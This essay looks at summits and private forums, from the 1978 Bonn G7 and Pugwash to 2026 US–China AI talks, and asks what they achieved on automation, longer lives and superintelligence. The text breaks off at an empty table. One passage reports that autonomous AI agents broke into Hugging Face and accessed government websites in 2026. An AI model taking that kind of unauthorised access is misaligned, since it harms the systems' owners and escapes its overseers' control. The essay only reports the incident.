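# Forums where world leaders discuss the long-term effects of AI, and what they have achieved

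## What leaders' forums are and how their record can be judged

A summit is a meeting that heads of state or government attend in person, instead of sending ministers or officials. Winston Churchill brought the word into diplomacy, according to The AsiaN's *Talking at the Top*. Leaders today meet at the G7 (seven rich democracies, joined by the European Union), the larger G20, the United Nations and many regional gatherings, several of which now regularly discuss AI. AI also has its own series of summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. None of these forums has the long-term effects of AI as its standing subject. The effects considered here are ever faster automation of work, much longer lives, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

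People have argued for decades about whether leaders' meetings achieve anything. Some famous ones had no lasting results, as The AsiaN points out, and holding more of them may lower the value of each. Judging any one forum requires knowing something about what a leader adds to a negotiation and how the final text is produced.

### What only a leader can do

Officials conduct most diplomacy, usually without needing a leader. A leader is needed when a bargain involves more than one ministry's policies. A finance minister can offer a tax change and an energy minister can offer a change in oil policy, but only a head of government can offer both in return for something from abroad.

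The standard example is the G7 summit in Bonn in 1978, where other governments wanted West Germany to stimulate its economy. The Strategist's *Fulfilling the promise of international summits* retells the political scientist Robert Putnam's study of what happened inside the German government. The central bank, the finance ministry, the business and banking lobbies and a key coalition party all pressed for a refusal. Only the Social Democrats, the trade unions and a small group in the chancellor's office and the economy ministry favoured the plan. Germany still agreed to the stimulus, as part of a package in which the United States promised to let its domestic oil prices rise to the world level, which the Europeans badly wanted. Putnam calls the range of deals that a government can get accepted at home its "win-set". Good preparation widens it, because supporters of an unpopular measure can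 point to what the country gets in return.

A leader's presence also creates a deadline, because leaders have to announce something before they fly home, while officials who are stuck can wait for the next round of talks. A commentary published by the World Economic Forum (2014) describes how the need for "deliverables" often forces agreement. The Canadian magazine Policy Options similarly argues that summits are largely talking shops, but that leaders can use them to break deadlocks among officials and inside international institutions. It quotes the former British diplomat Nicholas Bayne, who said a summit should "concentrate the mind".

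Finally, leaders can give their officials a mandate, which is permission to negotiate something they previously had no authority to discuss. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did this when they met in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House afterwards announced an official dialogue between the two countries on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November. They would also set up an incident channel, through which either government could warn the other of a serious AI accident or misuse. The leaders did not settle which incidents would count, since a mandate typically opens a subject for discussion and leaves the content to others.

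### How a summit is made

The host of each summit picks the date, the guests and most of the agenda. In the G7, the role of host rotates each year; the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) lists Canada as host for 2025 and France for 2026. Each leader appoints a sherpa, an official who prepares the summit on the leader's behalf and negotiates most of its text beforehand.

Months before the leaders meet, the host's sherpa circulates a draft. The other sherpas put square brackets around any words they cannot accept and often add their own wording next to them. One delegation might want leaders to "commit to" sharing the results of safety tests on AI models, and another might want them only to "consider" it. Both verbs stay in brackets until one side gives way or the sherpas agree on a third. The sherpas spend most of the negotiation at this stage removing brackets, and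 they pass the few that remain to the leaders.

Peter Boehm, Canada's sherpa for the 2018 G7 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, described this process in Policy Magazine's *Policy Q&A*. The sherpas first finished seven single-issue statements, subject to the leaders' approval, and left the communiqué, the main text, until last. If they couldn't reach consensus on it, they planned to turn it into a chair's statement, which a host issues in its own name and which commits nobody else. They held long meetings two weeks before the summit and then worked through two nights at the summit. The last dispute, which they had to pass upward, was over how to word a reference to "the rules-based international order".

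Trump soon told US officials not to endorse the communiqué, which Angela Merkel called "sobering and somewhat depressing", according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the following year in Biarritz, decided not to have a communiqué. Tense summits can produce long agreed texts and calmer ones none, so an agreed text is a poor guide to how well a summit went.

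Any text that a summit issues is called a communiqué or declaration. It is politically binding but has no legal force, so no court or treaty body can make a government keep a promise in it. Such a promise is called a voluntary commitment, a term that also covers public promises by companies. Any pressure to keep it comes from the fear of embarrassment. The World Economic Forum commentary argues that this pressure is fairly effective because leaders will not want to be seen backsliding, even on pledges that their peers pushed them to make. That seems right for pledges that are specific and tracked. It is much less convincing for the rest, because follow-up depends on officials reporting back and on the next host, who has their own priorities, giving time to last year's promises. It also depends on verification, some way for others to check that a promise has been kept, and many declarations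 do not provide for it.

### Formal and informal forums

In formal forums, such as the G7 and the UN General Assembly, governments meet with an official mandate and a fixed or invited membership, and they leave an agreed record. Informal forums have no such mandate and are often private, and what participants say does not bind their governments. For example, participants in the Bilderberg meeting, a private annual conference of politicians and business people, take no votes and issue no declaration. The same prime minister can attend both kinds of forum.

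Many meetings mix formal and informal talks. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, small informal sessions and one-to-one contacts ran alongside the formal negotiations, according to the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. The heads of companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) also joined high-level policy meetings at the summit. They had no mandate from any government, but their actions probably matter more to the long-term effects of AI than the policies of most states that were absent.

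Diplomats also sort talks by who is in the room:

- Track one means officials talking to officials. The US–China dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on is an example.
- Track 1.5 puts officials and private experts in the same meeting. The Xiangshan Forum in Beijing, where defence officials and scholars discuss security, works this way.
- Track two has private experts only. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to talk about nuclear weapons, and each spoke for himself.

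Officials can commit their governments but must follow instructions. Private experts are free to propose ideas that no government has approved, but someone then has to take those ideas to a person with the power to act on them.

### The three long-term subjects

Automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines, and it accelerates when the pace of that transfer rises. If machines take over a steady one per cent of paid work each year, schools and labour markets have some chance of adjusting. If they take over one per cent this year, two the next and four the year after, a government that plans on last year's pace will be too late every time. AI makes this acceleration possible because it can do mental as well as physical work, including some of the work of building better AI.

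Extended longevity means a large increase in how long people live, through medicine that slows or repairs ageing. This differs from a rise in life expectancy, which is an average and often rises because fewer children die. A country can raise its life expectancy by ten years without anybody living longer than the oldest people already do. Whether the added years are healthy matters just as much, since people of ninety could work if they were well but would need care if they were ill. Extended longevity is linked to AI by the hope that AI will speed up the biological research it depends on.

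Superintelligence has several definitions, which agree that it must be both broad and more capable than humans. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures and calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else would not meet either definition.

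Since September 2026 the US government has used almost the same phrase, "super intelligence", for ordinary AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that American documents, "and hopefully the world's", would use the new name because "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). On 29 September he signed an order telling US agencies to use the name, which the White House publicised the same day (*Fact Sheet*, 2026).

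*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers, while existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, published by the government's GovInfo service. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans, so an email spam filter qualifies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that until Congress acts, only the vocabulary has changed, and organisations have to manage two sets of terms for what may be the same systems.

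Usage was still uneven in early December. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that called one programme its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu expected Congress to reserve "SI" for systems at or near actual superintelligence. The spelling usually shows which sense a writer intends, because the industry writes "superintelligence" and the federal order writes "Super Intelligence". The two sound the same in speech, which can mislead anyone who follows diplomacy. The White House says that China also agreed to use "SI", so the two countries now have a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" whose title could cover any kind of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence,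 which in the government's new usage would mean banning all AI.

### A test in three steps

Judging a forum's record means asking separately what its participants agreed, what they then carried out, and what changed in the world as a result.

It is easy to find out what leaders agreed, since the text is usually public. The more important question is how much of it a government could be held to. A government that promises to publish test results by June can be shown to have broken its promise, whereas recognising "the importance of safety testing" doesn't commit it to any action.

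Finding out which promises governments carried out takes more work, and the answer depends on who is reporting. A government's account of its own performance is weaker evidence than an outside inspection. For many years, outside researchers have scored how well G7 and G20 members keep their promises, so at least those two groups have scores, though these can be disputed.

Showing that anything changed as a result is much harder. One difficulty is that a government can keep a promise to the letter without any effect, for instance by opening an AI safety office that never tests a model. The other is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the summit. At Brisbane in 2014, for example, G20 leaders promised an "additional" 2.1% of growth over five years, according to the World Economic Forum commentary. The extra growth could only be measured against a forecast, so a missed target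 might mean that governments broke their promises or only that the forecast was too optimistic.

States also tend to promise what they already plan to do, because this adds pledges to the declaration without requiring any new action. Suppose that leaders at a summit make ten pledges and keep six, but four of those six were already under way before the summit. The host will report a success rate of 60%, while a sceptic will credit the summit with only two pledges, or 20%.

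The sceptic's estimate is closer, but subtracting all four projects already under way assumes they would have been finished anyway. Such projects do get cancelled, and a public promise may save one. If each of the four had a 90% chance of being finished without the summit, each of the two new ones had a 25% chance, and the broken pledges would have failed anyway, the expected number of completed pledges without the summit is 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.25 = 4.1. Governments completed six, so the summit added about 1.9, which is almost exactly the sceptic's figure. If budgets were tight and the four projects had only an even chance, the expected number falls to 2.5 and the summit's contribution rises to 3.5. The pledges and results are the same in both cases, but the estimate nearly doubles because it depends on a probability that nobody can look up.

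Several kinds of evidence can help show how likely it is that a summit caused a measure. A budget line that predates the summit suggests that the money was coming anyway. Comparing participants with countries that stayed away helps a little, but the countries that sign up are often the ones that were already willing. Research on whether treaties work has the same problem. The best evidence is a record of who opposed the measure at home and how close they were to winning. Putnam had such a record for the Bonn summit, so the German stimulus is better evidence of the value of summits than most declarations with far more pledges.

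## Why automation, longer lives and superintelligence have had no common venue

Governments regularly discuss work, ageing and AI, but they send different officials to separate forums for each. Labour ministries handle work, health and social affairs ministries handle ageing, and technology or security officials usually handle AI. Heads of government rarely attend the specialised meetings on any of these subjects.

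### Where governments discuss each subject

The main global body for work is the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in Geneva in which employers and trade unions vote alongside governments. On 12 June 2026 its annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first treaty with binding standards for gig work, meaning jobs that people get through apps, such as driving and delivery. Delegates passed it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (EPLO, 2026). Its subjects include pay, safety, social security and "algorithmic management", the use of software to assign tasks and supervise workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention protects the self-employed as well as employees, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026).

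The convention is a stronger result than most summits produce because it will bind every state that ratifies it. But it regulates how platforms treat the workers they have, so if a ride-hailing company switched entirely to self-driving cars, it would have no drivers for the convention to protect.

The ILO's director-general, Gilbert Houngbo, raised AI more broadly at the same conference. He called for a "human-centred" approach and said the future of work would depend on policies and institutions as well as technology, according to Digital Watch's *ILO chief calls for human-centred AI governance at labour conference*. The ILO's Governing Body was due in November to consider separate conclusions on AI in manufacturing. The trade union federation IndustriALL welcomed the conclusions because many countries have little or no regulation of their own. All of this concerns the treatment of workers,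 and the ILO cannot decide how fast companies automate or who pays tax on the profits.

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has a wider remit that includes employment, pensions, tax and AI. In 2019 its members adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments, and it hosted the talks that led to a 2021 deal on a 15% minimum corporate tax. It comes closer than any other organisation to covering automation and ageing together. But it mostly produces data and recommendations, and neither China nor India is a member. Its AI principles focus on making AI trustworthy and give little guidance on what governments should do if AI far exceeds human ability.

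Ageing has a longer history at the UN, which held world assemblies on it in Vienna in 1982 and Madrid in 2002. Each adopted a plan of action on matters such as income, health care and the place of older people in society. Governments were preparing for populations with a larger share of old people, not for individuals who live far longer than anyone does now. The same is true of the UN Decade of Healthy Ageing, which runs from 2021 to 2030. CIVICUS Lens' *Rights in an ageing world* says the Decade has promoted age-friendly environments and better access to long-term care, but that it is voluntary and only a treaty can create enforceable rights.

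Governments are now drafting a binding treaty on the rights of older people. A UN working group in New York spent 14 years examining how well existing human rights law protects them, according to HelpAge International's *UN Passes Landmark Resolution to Protect the Human Rights of Older People*. The Human Rights Council in Geneva took over on 3 April 2025, when it set up a new group to write the treaty. The Council approved by consensus a proposal from Argentina, Brazil, the Gambia, the Philippines and Slovenia, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Rights of Older Persons*.

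The new group held its first full session in July 2026. According to the United Nations' transcript of the opening, *1st Meeting, 1st session of the Intergovernmental Working Group on Older Persons*, the Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights cited a projection that people aged 65 and over will outnumber children under 18 by the late 2070s. She listed the problems that a treaty should address, including ageism, abuse, inadequate social protection and gaps in long-term care. Chile, Portugal, Brazil and South Africa, which spoke first, kept to similar subjects. Brazil mentioned "increasing longevity", but only to describe the demographic change already under way. None of the four raised the possibility that people might commonly live to 120. This would matter for the drafting, because a treaty that defined an older person as anyone over 60 would then cover most of adult life.

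Before 2023, no intergovernmental body had a mandate to deal with superintelligence (AI much more capable than people), so governments had no obvious place to discuss it. Existing forums dealt with AI that was already in use or expected soon. UN arms-control meetings had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, and UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly rich democracies launched in 2020, had working groups on responsible AI, data, innovation and the future of work.

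### What Xi and Putin said in Beijing

Leaders have very rarely been heard discussing much longer human lives with each other. In the best-known case, a live microphone accidentally picked up less than a minute of conversation on 3 September 2025, as Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, walked with Kim Jong Un to the viewing platform for a military parade in Beijing.

The Associated Press account of Xi and Putin's conversation, published in Newsday (2025), relies heavily on their interpreters. Xi spoke first, and his interpreter said in Russian that people once rarely lived to 70, but now at 70 "you are still a child". Putin's words are inaudible, but his interpreter told Xi in Chinese that, as biotechnology developed over the next few decades, organ transplants would continue and people would become younger and "perhaps even achieve immortality". A voice then said that, according to some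 predictions, people might live to 150 within this century.

The Reuters report in Global News' *Putin and Xi heard discussing organ transplants, immortality on hot mic* (2025) attributes the prediction to Xi. The Associated Press was less sure, because the sound cut out in the middle and the number was spoken in a much quieter voice. It also reported that the Russian interpreter gave the figure as 100, so Putin may have heard a much lower number than the one in the headlines.

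Putin confirmed the subject of the conversation at a news conference later that day. He said that Xi had brought up life expectancy, that the former Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi used to promote the topic, and that organ replacement gave people reason to hope for a longer active life. The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and Immortality* adds that he cited UN projections on ageing and said the changes would have social, political and economic consequences. This was about as close as either leader came to discussing the policy questions. China's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters. Two days later Reuters withdrew its video because Chinese state television had revoked permission to use it, according to ThePrint's *Reuters withdraws Xi, Putin longevity video* (2025). Reuters told The Intercept (2025) that it stood by the accuracy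 of its reporting.

Putin's interest in longevity goes beyond this exchange. A Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima describes a $26 billion Russian state programme, "New Health Preservation Technologies", which includes work on organ printing and on a gene therapy to slow the ageing of cells. BSS's *Russia strives for life expectancy of over 80 years, says Putin* (2022) reports that he told an AI conference in Moscow that year that Russia would use AI to help raise its life expectancy above 80. At the same annual conference in November 2025, he said that people might live to 150 but would still find it too short, according to UNN's *Putin said that life expectancy in Russia could be 150 years*. However, these were speeches at a domestic event and committed no other country to anything. The official business of the Beijing visit included more than 20 agreements between Russia and China,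 on subjects ranging from energy to AI, but the remarks about longevity were made informally on the red carpet.

### Why the subjects belong together

If everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 80, they work for 45 years and are retired for 15, a ratio of three to one. If they live to 100 and still stop work at 65, retirement lasts 35 years and the ratio falls to about 1.3. If they live to 150, the age someone mentioned in Beijing, it falls to about 0.5. A person who lives to 100 could restore the three-to-one ratio by working until 80, provided that they are healthy and somebody wants to employ them.

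Automation makes that last condition doubtful, and it also affects who can pay for pensions. Many countries fund today's pensions largely from taxes on today's wages. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, including 60 in wages, the same number of people at every adult age, and pensions worth half the average wage. The table shows the tax rate needed to cover pensions if people lived longer, and then if automation also cut wages to 40 while pensions kept their original value. In the last row, automation also raises national income by half.

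| Case | National income | Wages | Cost of pensions | Tax rate if only wages are taxed | Tax rate if all income is taxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People live to 80 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 17% | 10% |
| People live to 100 | 100 | 60 | 23 | 39% | 23% |
| People live to 100 and wages fall | 100 | 40 | 23 | 58% | 23% |
| People live to 100, wages fall and income rises | 150 | 40 | 23 | 58% | 16% |

In the last row the country is 50% richer than at the start, yet it would have to take more than half of all wages to pay its pensions, whereas a 16% tax on all income would be enough. So automation could make long retirements affordable, but only if the government can tax profits as well as wages. Because companies can move profits to countries that tax them less, one government's pension policy would then depend on the tax policies of others. Leaders can sometimes solve this kind of problem with a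 package deal, as they did at Bonn in 1978.

Superintelligence could change every number in the table. If AI could do nearly all mental work, wages might fall far below 40 and income might rise far above 150. AI might also speed up research on ageing, so that people began living longer at the same time. Pension promises last for decades (someone who starts work at 20 in 2026 will turn 65 in 2071), so it is risky to set them without considering superintelligence. Other parts of the subject are less connected to pensions. The danger of losing control of a very capable system, for example, has little to do with them, and a forum could reasonably discuss it alone.

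The 2019 G20 summit in Osaka came fairly close to a joint agenda. Its declaration dealt with population ageing and welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, but did not cover greatly extended lifespans or superintelligence. No leaders' agenda seems to have combined all three subjects, although a small or private meeting could have done so without anyone reporting it.

### Why no leaders' agenda has joined them

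The simplest explanation is that mandates are divided. An ILO delegate who proposed a debate on slowing the ageing process would be out of order, and so would a delegate to the ageing group who wanted to discuss the control of superintelligence. Officials also have a reason to keep mandates separate, since a joint forum would give other ministries a say in their subject. This explains the behaviour of officials well, but it is less convincing for leaders, who have authority over all the ministries involved and can create new mandates. Governments showed that they can reassign even a long-settled subject when they moved ageing from New York to Geneva in 2025, after 14 years. Divided mandates slow progress, but they probably persist because no leader has cared enough to combine them.

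Elections may explain part of that lack of interest, but not all of it. A leader who faces voters in three years gets little credit for preventing a pension crisis in 2060 and plenty of blame for raising the retirement age now. But Xi and Putin have governed for many years without facing a competitive election, and they too have left longevity to a conversation before a parade and to national programmes.

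Events in 2026 weakened this explanation further, at least for AI. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), an AFP report, describes US lawmakers under growing pressure to curb or slow AI from voters who fear that it could displace workers and upend society. Politicians therefore have a reason to act on automation before the next election. No comparable group of voters is pressing them about greatly extended lifespans, so the explanation still seems right for that issue.

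Another common explanation is that experts disagree about timing. If some expect superintelligence within a few years and others expect it in fifty or never, a leader can always find a respectable adviser who says there is no hurry. This explanation has been weaker since July 2026, when autonomous systems built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three US federal agencies and had tried to access an Australian government site. These systems caused an international incident without being superintelligent, so governments had something to discuss whatever they believed about timing.

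The companies' heads still disagreed about what to do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for leading firms to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger. Uncertainty about dates is a weak argument against having a forum, because governments plan for pandemics and earthquakes without knowing when they will come, and a forum takes years to become useful. The disagreement is a better reason for leaving longevity alone, because no event has yet forced governments to address it in the same way.

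Rivalry between the United States and China limits what the two governments will promise each other about AI. Each worries that the other would use a slowdown to catch up or pull ahead. Trump has urged fast, unrestricted development to outpace China. Yet in September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Rivalry therefore does not stop leaders from setting up a venue, though it may well limit what they achieve there. Rivalry also can't explain why longevity has no forum, because a treatment that slows ageing in one country doesn't make another country less safe, and governments already share a great deal of medical research.

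### The White House meeting of 29 September 2026

Another difficulty for leaders is that private companies build the most capable AI. Heads of government could negotiate about nuclear weapons because their governments owned them. Before a government makes a promise to other countries about AI, it may have to persuade a company to carry it out.

Trump hosted executives from most of the leading American companies for lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that the vice president, the treasury secretary and the Speaker of the House were also there. There were 31 guests, and those reported were all executives and American officials, so this was a national meeting, even though its subject affects every country.

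Trump said afterwards that he and the companies had signed a voluntary accord. According to *Trump's AI summit* (Kumar, 2026), the companies agreed to add safeguards so that their systems operate as intended, to find and fix problems, and to work with independent auditors to assess whether the safeguards are effective. They also agreed to prevent their systems from accessing or hacking other systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it with a constitution. He proposed a ten-member board to oversee AI safety, but two days later nobody had announced its members.

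The promise about hacking is fairly specific, and it matches the incidents of that summer. If an AI agent breaks into another government website, outsiders will be able to say that its developer failed. They will find it much harder to tell whether a system operates "as intended", since the company decides what it intended. Most voluntary commitments have no checks at all, so the independent auditors are an improvement, but their value depends on who picks them and whether they can publish their findings. The president gave up much of his leverage the same day by promising that he would "never stifle" the growth of AI and telling reporters that the companies understood that they "have to self-police". He added that the Justice Department and the FBI provided regulation automatically, but they mostly act after somebody has broken a law, and there may be no law against building a dangerous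 system.

The executives also agreed to make data centres more popular with their neighbours by giving money to local schools or helping reduce energy costs. This is closer to ordinary politics than to the long-term effects of AI. The accounts by Kinnard and Kumar mention no commitment on displaced workers, pensions or longer lives, although fear for jobs was one reason for the pressure on Congress.

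The meeting shows that private ownership doesn't prevent a leader from bringing the right people together, at least when most of the companies are in the leader's own country. But private ownership is still a good explanation for weak commitments. The day before the lunch, OpenAI had stopped the release of a new model over safety concerns. The company announced that decision itself, and its rivals remained free to release their models. A prime minister whose country has no leading AI company can invite the same executives, but has much less to threaten or offer them than Trump does.

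### Objections to global rules

Some governments don't want any international rules on AI. Trump told the UN a week before the lunch that the United States opposed them, and ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reports that he "rejects" any global attempts to regulate the technology. There are serious arguments for this position. Rules negotiated worldwide could be out of date before they took effect, and governments that ignored them would gain an advantage over those that complied. The rules could also give governments with no AI industry a veto over those that have one.

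This explanation became stronger in 2026 because the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, stated its objection so openly. Most governments have not turned against global rules in general, as the work in Geneva on older persons and gig workers shows. They were even willing to regulate how companies use software to manage workers. The resistance is mainly to rules on how companies develop AI, and it matters so much because those rules would not work without the United States.

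### Whether a single venue would help

Many people would argue that a common forum is unnecessary because specialised bodies have expertise and settled procedures, and the ILO's convention is a more solid achievement than anything a general conversation among leaders is likely to produce. In 2011 the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued similarly about climate policy. They thought a loose set of overlapping institutions could adapt better than one comprehensive regime, partly because the other institutions could continue if one failed.

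A single venue might also do harm, because the three subjects need different participants. A treaty on the rights of older people should include every country, whereas a first agreement on superintelligence might need only the few that could build it. Negotiating both together would let nearly 200 governments delay an urgent agreement on superintelligence over other issues. The reaction to the Beijing recording also showed that many officials still find talk of living to 150 faintly ridiculous, so a forum that discussed it might lose credibility on AI safety.

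These are good arguments against one organisation writing rules on all three subjects, but they are weaker against leaders discussing the connections once a year at a summit they already attend. The tax problem in the table is outside the existing bodies' work, because the ILO doesn't set taxes, the ageing group is writing a human rights treaty, and safety talks are about dangerous systems. Finance ministers could take it up at the G20, which is a natural place because it includes China and India and already receives work on tax from the OECD. They could start by asking each member how its pension system would cope if wages fell to 40% of national income while people lived ten years longer. Members could answer without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive or accepting a global rule.

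## Unofficial meetings: Pugwash, Davos, Bilderberg and the scientists' dialogues on AI

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a series of meetings on nuclear weapons, are the best-documented case of private experts trying to get new ideas to governments. They give some idea of what to expect from the similar meetings scientists now hold on AI. Davos and Bilderberg attract far more powerful guests, but it is much harder to find out what those meetings achieve.

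### How Pugwash began

In London on 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read reporters a warning about nuclear war signed by 11 people. Signing it was one of Albert Einstein's last public acts, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). The signatories were responding to the hydrogen bomb, according to Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020). They urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and asked scientists to "assemble in conference" to discuss the danger.

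The conference took two years to arrange. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for it. In July 1957, 22 scientists came to Pugwash, four of them from the Soviet Union. ISYP's *What is Pugwash?* lists the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia among the other countries represented. Russell stayed at home but recorded a message for the participants, according to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*.

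That December the organisers set up a five-member committee, which decided whom to invite to later conferences. It often relied on personal recommendations, and attending once did not guarantee another invitation. The committee insisted on what is now called the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. It also set aside small rooms for private conversations and arranged concerts, picnics and walks so people could talk informally.

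Pugwash participants were only partly independent of their governments. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organisation for many years, said they were "representing nobody but ourselves", but the Soviet government chose its scientists for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Kraft and Sachse add that participants regularly defended their own country's position, especially during a crisis.

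### How ideas reached governments

State control made Soviet scientists less free than Western ones to criticise their government, but it also made it easier for them to be heard. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". Scientists such as Aleksandr Topchiev had direct links to the Kremlin, so a proposal that interested them could reach the Soviet leadership quickly. Rotblat in Britain and his colleague Eugene Rabinowitch in the United States were political outsiders who often had to rely on better-connected friends.

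Western governments became more interested in Pugwash after its 1960 conference in Moscow and started sending policy advisers and defence experts. Participants came to include Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser. By then some meetings were closer to track 1.5 than to track two.

### The sealed seismic stations

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating in Geneva since October 1958 to ban nuclear tests. Underground tests were the main obstacle because distant instruments could detect the shock from an explosion but not always distinguish it from an earthquake. Experts had proposed a worldwide network of monitoring posts with international staff, backed by on-site inspections. The Soviet government suspected that foreign inspectors would spy.

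At the 1962 Pugwash conference, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested a way to reduce the need for foreign staff and inspectors. Governments would place sealed, unstaffed recording instruments, soon nicknamed "black boxes", in areas with many earthquakes. An international body or the other side would have some control over the equipment and its data. Better records from nearby would help experts identify more of the earthquakes, leaving fewer suspicious events to inspect.

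The idea reached heads of government within months. On 22 November 1962 a member of parliament asked Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, about sealed instruments. Macmillan replied that any idea that might narrow the gap with the Soviet Union deserved careful consideration (Hansard, 1962). The following month Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he might accept two or three inspections a year, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. By March 1963 Khrushchev was also proposing black boxes, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

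The Americans first asked for 10 to 12 inspections a year and gradually came down to seven, while the Soviet Union refused to go above three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. In principle, the black boxes could have closed this gap. If, for example, distant instruments left 50 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union each year, seven inspections would check 14% of them and three would check 6%. If the black boxes showed that 35 of the 50 were earthquakes, three inspections would check 20% of the remaining 15. The Soviet Union could have kept its limit, and the Americans would have checked a larger share of the unexplained tremors than with seven inspections and no boxes.

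This only works if the boxes can be trusted. Macmillan told parliament that they might be open to "spoofing", meaning interference with the instruments. Governments would also need a very large number of them, and servicing and replacing them could bring back many of the foreign visitors the boxes were meant to make unnecessary. Britain still wanted on-site inspections, and the American government saw the boxes as an addition to inspections and its own detection systems.

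The talks stayed deadlocked, and in late May 34 US senators proposed a partial ban instead. The three governments signed one in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but allowed them underground, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016). The scientists had designed the black boxes for underground tests, so they were not needed for this treaty.

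Judged by the three steps used for summits, the black boxes have a mixed record. The idea is unusually easy to trace from a private conference to the positions of governments, but those governments never agreed to install the boxes. The proposal may have helped indirectly by keeping the two sides talking, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public fear of radioactive fallout gave leaders much stronger reasons to sign an agreement.

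### How much credit Pugwash deserves

Some historians give Pugwash a good deal of credit. Kai-Henrik Barth argues that the conferences generated ideas that shaped foreign policy, particularly on the 1963 test ban treaty and the 1968 non-proliferation treaty. Bernd Kubbig, who studied the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, calls the scientists "icebreakers". Politicians including Mikhail Gorbachev and the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt said the work was useful, and Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

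Kraft and Sachse are more cautious. Participants wrote much of the early history themselves, and governments still keep many nuclear documents secret. The organisers left few papers because they preferred to settle sensitive business in person or by telephone. It is also unclear what should count as influence. If a scientist repeated a conference remark to an adviser, who later mentioned it to a minister, nobody could say how much difference it made.

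Others may also deserve credit for the treaty. Allen Pietrobon, for example, has studied the role of Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963. Cousins also worked unofficially, so his role supports the case for private diplomacy in general but weakens the claim that Pugwash in particular produced the treaty.

Governments that had distrusted Pugwash started sending their own advisers, which they would hardly have done if they expected to learn nothing. This is more convincing evidence that Pugwash was useful than its long life, which Kraft and Sachse suggest is a sign of usefulness. Longevity is weak evidence because an organisation can survive for decades if its members enjoy the meetings.

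### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest AI equivalent is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first in 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs. Pugwash also learned to be careful about funding, and its American members eventually broke with Eaton because his friendship with Khrushchev had become embarrassing.

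The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes four meetings.

| Place and date | Participants included | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|---|
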